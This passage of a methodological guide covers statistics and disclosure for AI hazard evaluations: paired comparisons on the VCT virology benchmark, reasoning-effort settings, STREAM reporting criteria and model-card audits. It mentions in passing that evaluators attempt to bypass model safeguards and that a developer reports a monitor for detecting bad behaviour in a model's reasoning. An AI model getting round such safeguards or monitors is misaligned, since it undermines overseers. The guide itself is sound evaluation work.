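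A gain that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that thinking has no effect. If the gain were one point with the same standard error, the interval would run from about −4 to +6 points, so thinking might still add five. To claim that a setting makes no important difference, an evaluator should decide beforehand what size of difference would matter, say three points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits fixed in advance. It also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If an evaluator's method often finds a difference between two sets of runs at the same setting, something is wrong with the method.

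*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does paired comparisons and allows for repeated answers to the same question. These comparisons require the result for every question, which outside readers rarely have. SecureBio, for example, publishes only summary statistics. It does this for a good reason, to keep developers from optimizing their models for particular questions.

In that case, a rule of thumb from Wang can help. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error with one run per model is usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. For a VCT score of 52%, the ordinary standard error is 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 in the example. Wang compared different models on tasks such as coding and mathematics, so the rule may be less accurate for two settings of one model on a biology test.

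### Using several runs per question

With several runs at each setting, the evaluator first averages the marks for each question. If ā_i is the average mark on question i with thinking on and b̄_i the average with thinking off, then

d_i = ā_i − b̄_i

gain = average of the d_i

SE = (standard deviation of the d_i) / √N

The calculation still has 322 data points, one per question, regardless of the number of runs. The settings can also have different numbers of runs, which helps if runs with thinking cost far more.

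Running each question more times reduces only the prediction noise. The rest of the error comes from real differences in how much thinking helps on each question, since another set might contain more questions that benefit. In the example, the variance of the difference with one run at each setting is about 0.196. The table assumes that prediction noise contributes 0.07 at each of the two settings, which leaves 0.056 from differences between questions. The last column gives the smallest true gain that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

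| Runs at each setting | Standard error of the gain | Smallest gain reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |

Five runs give most of the improvement possible from repeating runs. The same five-point gain would have a z-score of about 3.1 with five runs, compared with 2.0 with one. But even unlimited runs on 322 questions wouldn't reliably detect a two-point gain, and many published effects of reasoning are about that size. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, under assumptions he considers reasonable and with no prediction noise.

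Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang gives the example of a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. An unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Per-question results also give a better estimate of the prediction noise. Many evaluators estimate it from the standard deviation of the final scores from a few runs, but this estimate is unreliable with so few scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on how often the answers to each question changed.

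### Reporting the best of several settings

Picking the best of several reasoning settings overstates the score in the same way as picking the best of several prompts. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true score. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the overestimate would be about 3.2 points.

That figure is too large for settings tested on the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises all five scores together and doesn't affect which is highest. Only error that differs between settings contributes to the bias, namely prediction noise and the chance that the questions suit one setting more than another. This error equals the paired standard error divided by √2, because a difference between two scores includes it once from each score. In the example, it is about 1.7 points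 with one run at each setting, so the best of five scores would be about 2.0 points too high. With ten runs at each setting, the bias would fall to about 1.2 points.

In a safety test, an overestimate of one or two points is cautious, though it could push a model over a threshold. The same error is more serious when the evaluator is measuring the effect of a setting. If the evaluator compares the best of five thinking configurations with a single score with thinking off, thinking will seem to help by a point or two even if it does nothing.

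An effort sweep raises a related problem, because comparing thinking off with four higher levels makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. Each of the four comparisons then needs a z-score of about 2.5, and the five-point gain from single runs would no longer pass. An evaluator who chooses one main comparison before seeing any results doesn't need the correction. The International Network considers this kind of advance planning, known as preregistration, best practice.

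### Keeping some questions for the final test

When an evaluator has to find settings by trial and error, the International Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator reads the model's answers to a few exploratory questions, compares settings on a large tuning set, and runs the chosen setting once on an evaluation set that nobody looked at during tuning. Luck on the tuning questions then does not affect the final score.

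VCT is so small that splitting it by the Network's suggested percentages would leave only 64 to 97 questions for evaluation. The standard error of a 52% score would then rise from 2.8 points to between 5.1 and 6.2. With one run per setting, the paired standard error of the difference between two settings would be 4.5 to 5.5 points, so a five-point gain could not be distinguished from chance. The split removes a bias of about two points but roughly doubles the standard error, so it is not worthwhile if the evaluator tried only a few settings. After hundreds of prompts, the bias would be larger and the split more worthwhile.

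The Network says its percentages are only a starting point and the absolute number of questions typically matters more. Alternatively, the evaluator can rotate the sets by dividing the benchmark into five parts, choosing the best setting on four of them, scoring that setting on the fifth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. Every question then counts towards the final score, and in each round the evaluator chooses the setting without using the questions it is scored on. The evaluator may choose different settings in different rounds, though, so the final score measures the method of choosing rather than any one setting.

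### This benchmark or questions like it

A result can be clear for the questions in a benchmark but uncertain for similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, so only prediction noise counts as error. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind, so variation from the choice of questions also counts as error.

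SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on VCT, two points above the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. If both scores have a run-to-run error of 0.3 points, the newer model is almost certainly better on these 322 questions. But when the scores are used to estimate performance on similar questions, the standard error is about 2.6 points for each model, or 3.7 for the difference if the results can't be paired. The published figures therefore don't show that the newer model would do better on a new set.

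Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

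Keller and colleagues also propose a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how capable each language model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In its simplest form,

log(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = a_j + b_i

where P_ij is the probability that model j answers question i correctly, a_j is the model's ability and b_i is how easy the question is. The method assumes that the b_i follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. On the test data, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on those extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

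The method also shows where repeated runs would help most. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore reduce the error more on the logic task, while the table task would benefit more from extra questions.

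For a hazard test, generalized accuracy is usually the better target, because the concern is how well a model would answer similar questions, beyond a particular set such as the 322 in VCT. Similar questions are those that the same kind of experts would write and select in the same way, so the interval around a VCT score doesn't cover the more hazardous virology that SecureBio left out.

To compare reasoning settings with a mixed model, an evaluator can let j stand for a setting instead of a language model. The simple formula then assumes that thinking changes the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount on every question. In the VCT example, 40 answers improved and 24 got worse, and some of those changes may reflect real differences between questions in how much thinking helps. Without a term that lets the effect of thinking vary by question, the interval around the gain will probably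 be too narrow.

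## Recording, disclosing and comparing scores

A score such as "51.5% on a troubleshooting benchmark" is hard to interpret and impossible to repeat unless the evaluator explains how they obtained it. A report should identify the exact model version, question set and answer format, along with the reasoning effort, token limit, temperature, tools and active safeguards. It should also give the number of attempts, how the evaluator combined them, and the uncertainty in the result. Few published reports include all of this.

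### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues released STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A reviewer gives a report half a point for meeting a criterion's stated minimum and a full point for giving further detail. The points measure only how well a developer describes a test, so a report can get full marks for a complete description of a badly designed test. A high total also doesn't mean that the model is safe. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

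Two of the six groups cover how the evaluator ran the model and what it scored.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions tested, whether any is identical to the released model, and whether it had the full safeguards | If the released model wasn't tested, an estimate of how its ability differs |
| Safeguards | Safeguards active in each test, and whether the evaluator tried to bypass them | How thorough those attempts were, or why there were none; the extent of refusals, if they affected the test |
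| Elicitation | A list of methods for each test, covering prompts, sampling strategy, tools and scaffolding | Close detail, including token or time ceilings, sampling parameters such as temperature, and example prompts if possible |
| Summary score | A suitable statistic, such as the mean | The figure in text, a table or a labelled chart, with a reason for choosing that statistic |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or a similar measure | The number of runs |
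| Alternative conditions | Results under major variations relevant to safety, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures for each variation, or an explanation of why there were none |

A report can meet the minimum for elicitation without stating the token ceiling or the temperature, which are required only for full credit. This is a serious gap for models that reason at length, because a reader who doesn't know the ceiling can't judge whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The elicitation criterion also doesn't include reasoning effort. Reporting the ceiling doesn't make up for this, because a model at low effort may use only a small part of the tokens allowed.

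McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, since the maximum usually shows the most concerning result. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so the best of 20 runs isn't comparable with the best of five. A report that gives a maximum also needs to give the number of runs, even though STREAM's minimum reporting requirements don't include it.

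### Whether reasoning effort is an alternative condition

STREAM gives different safeguards and tool access as examples of alternative conditions. A note adds that varying the sampling or generation strategy is typically not enough. This stops a developer from earning credit by running a benchmark at two temperatures, which might hardly change the score. It is unclear whether the note also excludes varying the reasoning effort.

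The criterion is meant to cover major variations that matter for safety, and effort often fits that description. On FRAMES, for example, a small amount of thinking more than quadrupled GPT-5's accuracy. Customers can also change the effort level themselves, which takes less work than getting around safeguards. A strict reviewer could still exclude effort because it is a setting for generating text, as temperature is.

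Reasoning effort should therefore count wherever users can choose it. Developers should be asked to compare both effort levels and safeguards, because if either comparison were enough, a developer could earn credit by testing several effort levels and never show how far refusals lowered the score. If a model has only one reasoning level, the developer can explain that in a sentence, and STREAM already gives full credit for an explanation.

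STREAM's own sample table, for an invented model, shows what goes wrong when a report changes several settings together.

| Elicitation | Limit | Scoring | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) |
| Additional scaffolding | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) |
| Additional scaffolding | Extended | Best-of-5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) |

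Only the scaffolding changes between the first two rows, so it is the most likely cause of the 5.3-point gain, unless the gain is due to chance. The score rises another 11.1 points between the last two rows, but the model gets a longer limit and the scoring switches to best-of-5, so the reader can't tell how much each change contributed.

Best-of-5 could account for the whole increase from 52.6% to 63.7%. Elsewhere in the standard, McCaslin and colleagues describe it as keeping the highest-scoring of five responses, which is the same as pass@5 if responses are scored against the answer key. Suppose a model always answers 47.9% of the questions correctly, has a 20% chance of solving each of another 23.5%, and never solves the rest. Its mean accuracy is 52.6%. With five attempts, it solves about 67% of the uncertain questions, and its score rises to 63.7% without any extra reasoning.

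The evaluator could separate the two effects without running the model again. Each question already has five answers under each limit, so the evaluator can calculate both the mean and best-of-5 scores for each limit. The difference between the two means would show the effect of the longer limit.

### What developers' reports include

Reed and colleagues assessed three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the chemical and biological benchmarks, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each applicable criterion fully, partly or not at all, and recorded their reasons. All three authors then discussed the judgements and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

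None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation. This was one of seven criteria, out of 23, that no report met even in part. The number of criteria a report met also varied by benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

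All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit doesn't show that the developers ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were checking reports against their own idea of good practice. But they chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available, and other developers' reports were probably worse. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

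A more recent example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), describes the biology questions in some detail but includes much less about how OpenAI ran the model. The table shows which settings the written test descriptions include.

| Tests of GPT-5.4 | Effort | Limit | Attempts | Tools | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four biology question sets | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | For one set, a second score with refusals counted as correct |
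| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not given | Not given | 16, scored as pass@12 | Linux machine with common hacking tools | Not given |
| CVE-Bench | Not given | Not given | 3, averaged | Remote access to the application, without its source code | Not given |
| Irregular's cyber challenges | xhigh | 1,000 turns per challenge | Average success rate, number not given | Not given | Not given |

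OpenAI also says that, for its capability tests as a whole, it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That probably wouldn't meet STREAM's minimum, which requires a list of methods for each test. The missing details should be easy to supply. The same card gives the effort level for a chart of how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning, and its cyber section gives the outside evaluator's effort level and turn limit in only a few words.

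Other developers have published more of their settings. SpaceXAI lists the reasoning effort as high for every hazard score in its Grok 4.6 model card. Meta's CWM report gives the token limit, each model's temperature and the reason Meta dropped the default system prompt. Readers can use these details to check whether CWM had enough tokens to reason and whether Meta treated the comparison models fairly.

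Developers also revise their reports. OpenAI published a newer card, for GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and updated its alignment section six days later. Anyone who quotes a score from a card should record the card's title and version date.

The same omissions are common outside safety testing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) combined nearly 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks into one database and checked which test details were reported with each score. They counted each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method as one entry. Of the 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the details they considered the minimum for repeating a test. The token ceiling was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

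For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outside evaluators, the developers' entries contained none of these minimum details, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may overstate how much developers leave out, because the database draws partly on leaderboards and automatic conversions and could easily lack a setting given in a report's appendix.

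Ghosh and colleagues require only the temperature and token limit for ordinary benchmarks, with additional details for agents. The database can also record reasoning settings, but an entry without them can still pass the minimum check. That check is too lenient for a model with several effort levels, because two entries could have the same temperature and token limit but come from very different amounts of reasoning.

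### Keeping records and disclosing them

An evaluator can disclose only what the records contain, so record-keeping has to begin before the first run. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, as well as the logs of any model that graded the answers. With these, the evaluator should save:

- the model version and the provider that served it
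- the inference settings, prompt templates and scoring rules
- the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the evaluation software
- a label showing whether each run was for debugging, tuning or the final result.

The labels matter most when an evaluator has tried many settings. Without them, someone could later mistake a promising tuning run for the final result. The Network also recommends recording the settings tried and rejected, with the reason for each change and its effect. A reader can then judge how much of the final score might come from picking the best of many attempts. The benchmark should have a version number that changes when anyone edits the questions or fixes a scoring fault.

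Unlike STREAM's elicitation criterion, the Network's guidance explicitly asks evaluators to report reasoning effort with their results. It also asks them to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

Outside evaluators have a standard called AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio helped develop it and has published how it applies it. For each evaluation, SecureBio commits to disclosing which model configurations it could use, when it had access, and which scaffolds, tools and other settings it chose. It will also say in its public report if it thinks its access was too limited to assess the model properly. This is useful because an evaluator with only a few days of access or a heavily filtered model may be unable to use the settings it would prefer.

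SecureBio also discloses whether it received funding and doesn't accept payment that depends on the results. It publishes its own report or statement where public disclosure is appropriate, so the developer's summary isn't the only account, and it corrects errors in public. This description comes from SecureBio's stated policies, not an independent audit. However, its report on GPT-5.5 did include the effort level, the access dates, the filter setting and the minimum number of runs.

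### What evaluators can safely publish

Some details of a hazard test could help an attacker. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would get the research question, the models tested, the general method, the main findings and, for public benchmarks, the full methods. Trusted groups such as government agencies and other developers would also get detailed methods. Information about specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need to act on it, such as the model's developer.

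The Forum puts details of "model enhancements", such as scaffolding and fine-tuning, in the middle level because they could show people how to get more dangerous help from a model. It acknowledges that many experts want these details published and that it found no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the general approach or the number of hours spent.

The Forum's concern is reasonable for a fine-tuning recipe or a prompt that gets around refusals, but much weaker for ordinary inference settings. Anyone planning to misuse a model can select the highest effort level without reading a safety report. Readers also learn nothing about a pathogen or a weakness in the safeguards from the token ceiling, the temperature, the number of runs or the presence of a search tool. A refusal rate is slightly more sensitive, since a very low one shows that the model rarely declines, but anyone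 with access could discover that by asking the model a few questions.

The government of Canada has published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the International Network (also called the AAIMES Network). The guidance similarly separates public readers, trusted bodies and developers. It recommends maximum transparency as the starting point. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance lists temperature and prompts as examples of settings, but not reasoning effort.

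It lists three things to withhold: hazardous questions and answers, findings that would help people bypass safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, evaluators can describe how they created and checked it, and perhaps write harmless example questions. None of these restrictions applies to the effort level or the token ceiling.

STREAM allows a third party to vouch for details that must stay private. A developer still gets credit if its report confirms that it shared the specific information with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about it. This works well for methods of bypassing safeguards, because the institute can confirm, without describing the methods, that they were strong enough to represent a capable attacker.

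An institute's assurance that elicitation was adequate can't replace reporting the ordinary settings. A reader may trust the assurance and still not know whether a score came from medium or maximum effort. Without that information, the reader can't compare the score with another model's or ask someone to repeat the test.

The Forum's brief includes an argument for disclosing more when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details are less useful to an attacker, and outsiders need them to check that weak elicitation didn't cause the low score. Developers may still have commercial reasons to keep some methods secret. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't have results removed because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also commits to saying whether any redaction materially affects its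 conclusions, which is a good rule for developers' own reports too.

### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented model, Heron 2, on an invented benchmark. It would fill about a page of a model report.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate the most the model can do on laboratory troubleshooting, not what a typical user gets |
| Model | Heron 2 checkpoint of 3 August 2026, on the developer's own servers. The released model had further safety training; the two scored within one point of each other on a public science benchmark |
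| Questions | All 200 in a private, text-only set, with six statements each. Credit only for selecting every true statement and no others. Random answers score 1.6% |
| Reasoning effort | Medium and max. The developer chose max as the main result before testing |
| Token ceiling | 64,000 per response, including reasoning |
| Temperature | 1.0 at both levels |
| Prompt | Default system prompt plus an instruction on answer format, printed in an appendix. The developer tuned the wording on 20 separate questions |
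| Attempts | Five runs at each level, scored as mean accuracy |
| Tools | None; the logs contain no tool calls |
| Safeguards | Content filter off, learned refusals still present. No attempt to bypass them, because the model refused less than 1% of the time |
| Other conditions | No run with web search, because search queries could expose the private questions |
| Human comparison | 14 molecular biologists recruited through a professional society, median 34%. They had 20 minutes per question and could use the web but not language models |
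| Withheld | The questions. A government institute has reviewed them, and its statement on their quality and relevance is in an appendix |

| Result | Medium effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 46.0% | 51.5% |
| 95% interval for similar questions | 39.7–52.3% | 45.2–57.8% |
| Mean reasoning tokens per question | 3,800 | 21,000 |
| Truncated answers, out of 1,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Refusals, out of 1,000 | 3 | 5 |

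The disclosure should also include the paired gain of 5.5 points (95% interval 1.8 to 9.2), because the overlapping intervals for the two separate scores make the gain look less certain than it is.

The two columns differ only in effort, so the reader can attribute the gain to effort with some confidence. Refusals and truncation are too rare to matter much, since the score at max effort would have risen by only 0.9 points if all nine affected answers had been right. If the developer had published only the 51.5%, someone comparing it with a rival's score at medium effort could have overstated Heron 2's advantage by about 5.5 points.

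### Comparing two published scores

Most pairs of published scores come with much less information than this. A reader can work through them in five steps:

1. Check that both scores come from the same questions, answer format and scoring rule.
2. List the effort, token ceiling, attempts, tools and safeguards for each score, and mark each setting as the same, different or missing.
3. If the settings match, or differ in ways that suit the purpose of the comparison, compare the scores and allow for chance error.
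4. If a difference can move a score in only one direction, work out the highest and lowest scores that would be possible under matched settings.
5. If those ranges overlap, or a missing setting could reverse the ranking, ask for the missing information and then, if necessary, a rerun.

SpaceXAI reports 67.4% on VCT for Grok 4.6, and SecureBio measured 52.0% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Before ranking the two models, a reader needs to confirm that both evaluators used the multiple-response format. OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores for o3 differed by about as much, probably because of the format. If the formats differ, the scores can't be compared, because no reliable formula converts scores from one format to the other.

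The same check applies to human baselines. For its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 with a consensus expert score of 54%, but its earlier report on o3 used the median expert score of 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 43.5%, which is above the median and below the consensus, so whether it is reported as better or worse than experts depends on which baseline the writer chooses.

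Settings missing from the page with the score may be in the report's general methods section or appendices. If the report doesn't state a setting, the reader shouldn't assume that the developer used the default or the maximum. Two scores from the same developer's report are more likely to share settings than scores from different organisations, but assuming that they do is still a guess unless the report confirms it.

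If the settings differ, the reader can often still draw a limited conclusion.

| Difference | What the reader can conclude | When to ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals or truncated answers marked wrong | The full score is between the published score and that score plus the share affected | The ranges for the two models overlap |
| One model tested at lower effort | Its best score is at least as high as the published one, apart from chance | The model tested at lower effort is behind |
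| Pass@k for one model, mean accuracy for the other | Mean accuracy is between pass@k divided by k and pass@k itself | The other model's score is inside that range |
| Web search for one model only | Very little, because search can supply both knowledge and leaked answers | Almost always, if the question is what the model knows |
| Effort level missing | Very little, because the effect varies so much between models | The ranking matters to a decision |

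Suppose model A scores 60% at low effort and model B scores 52% at maximum effort. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, A is probably the more capable model on this test, since it scores higher with less reasoning. If A had scored 52% and B 60%, the reader couldn't rank them, because A might overtake B at maximum effort. The only way to find out would be to rerun A at that level.

Now suppose B's 60% is a pass@5 score. Its mean accuracy could be anything from 12%, if it got each of the questions it solved right only once in five attempts, to 60%, if it got them right every time. A model with a mean accuracy of 65% is ahead of B in any case, but a model with 40% might be ahead or behind. The evaluator can calculate B's mean accuracy from the answers in the saved logs, without running B again.

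A missing effort level is harder to correct for. In published comparisons on other subjects, raising the level has changed scores by anything from a small loss to a gain of 20 points or more, so there is no standard adjustment. The reader should first ask the evaluator for the level, since a one-line reply may be enough to establish it. If the effort levels remain unknown, two scores five points apart are best treated as unranked.

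A request for a rerun should name the model version, the effort level, a token ceiling high enough to avoid truncation, and the number of runs, and it should ask for a paired comparison of the two models. Ideally, one evaluator would run both models. For a private benchmark such as VCT, SecureBio could do this and publish the paired difference with its interval, without releasing the result for each question.

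Independent reruns are still rare. Ghosh and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had results from only one party. Of 181 sets of results from several organisations using the same measure, 94 contained scores that differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold does not allow for chance, so some of these disagreements may be noise. When nobody can rerun a test, a reader comparing two models should quote both scores with any known settings and leave the models unranked.
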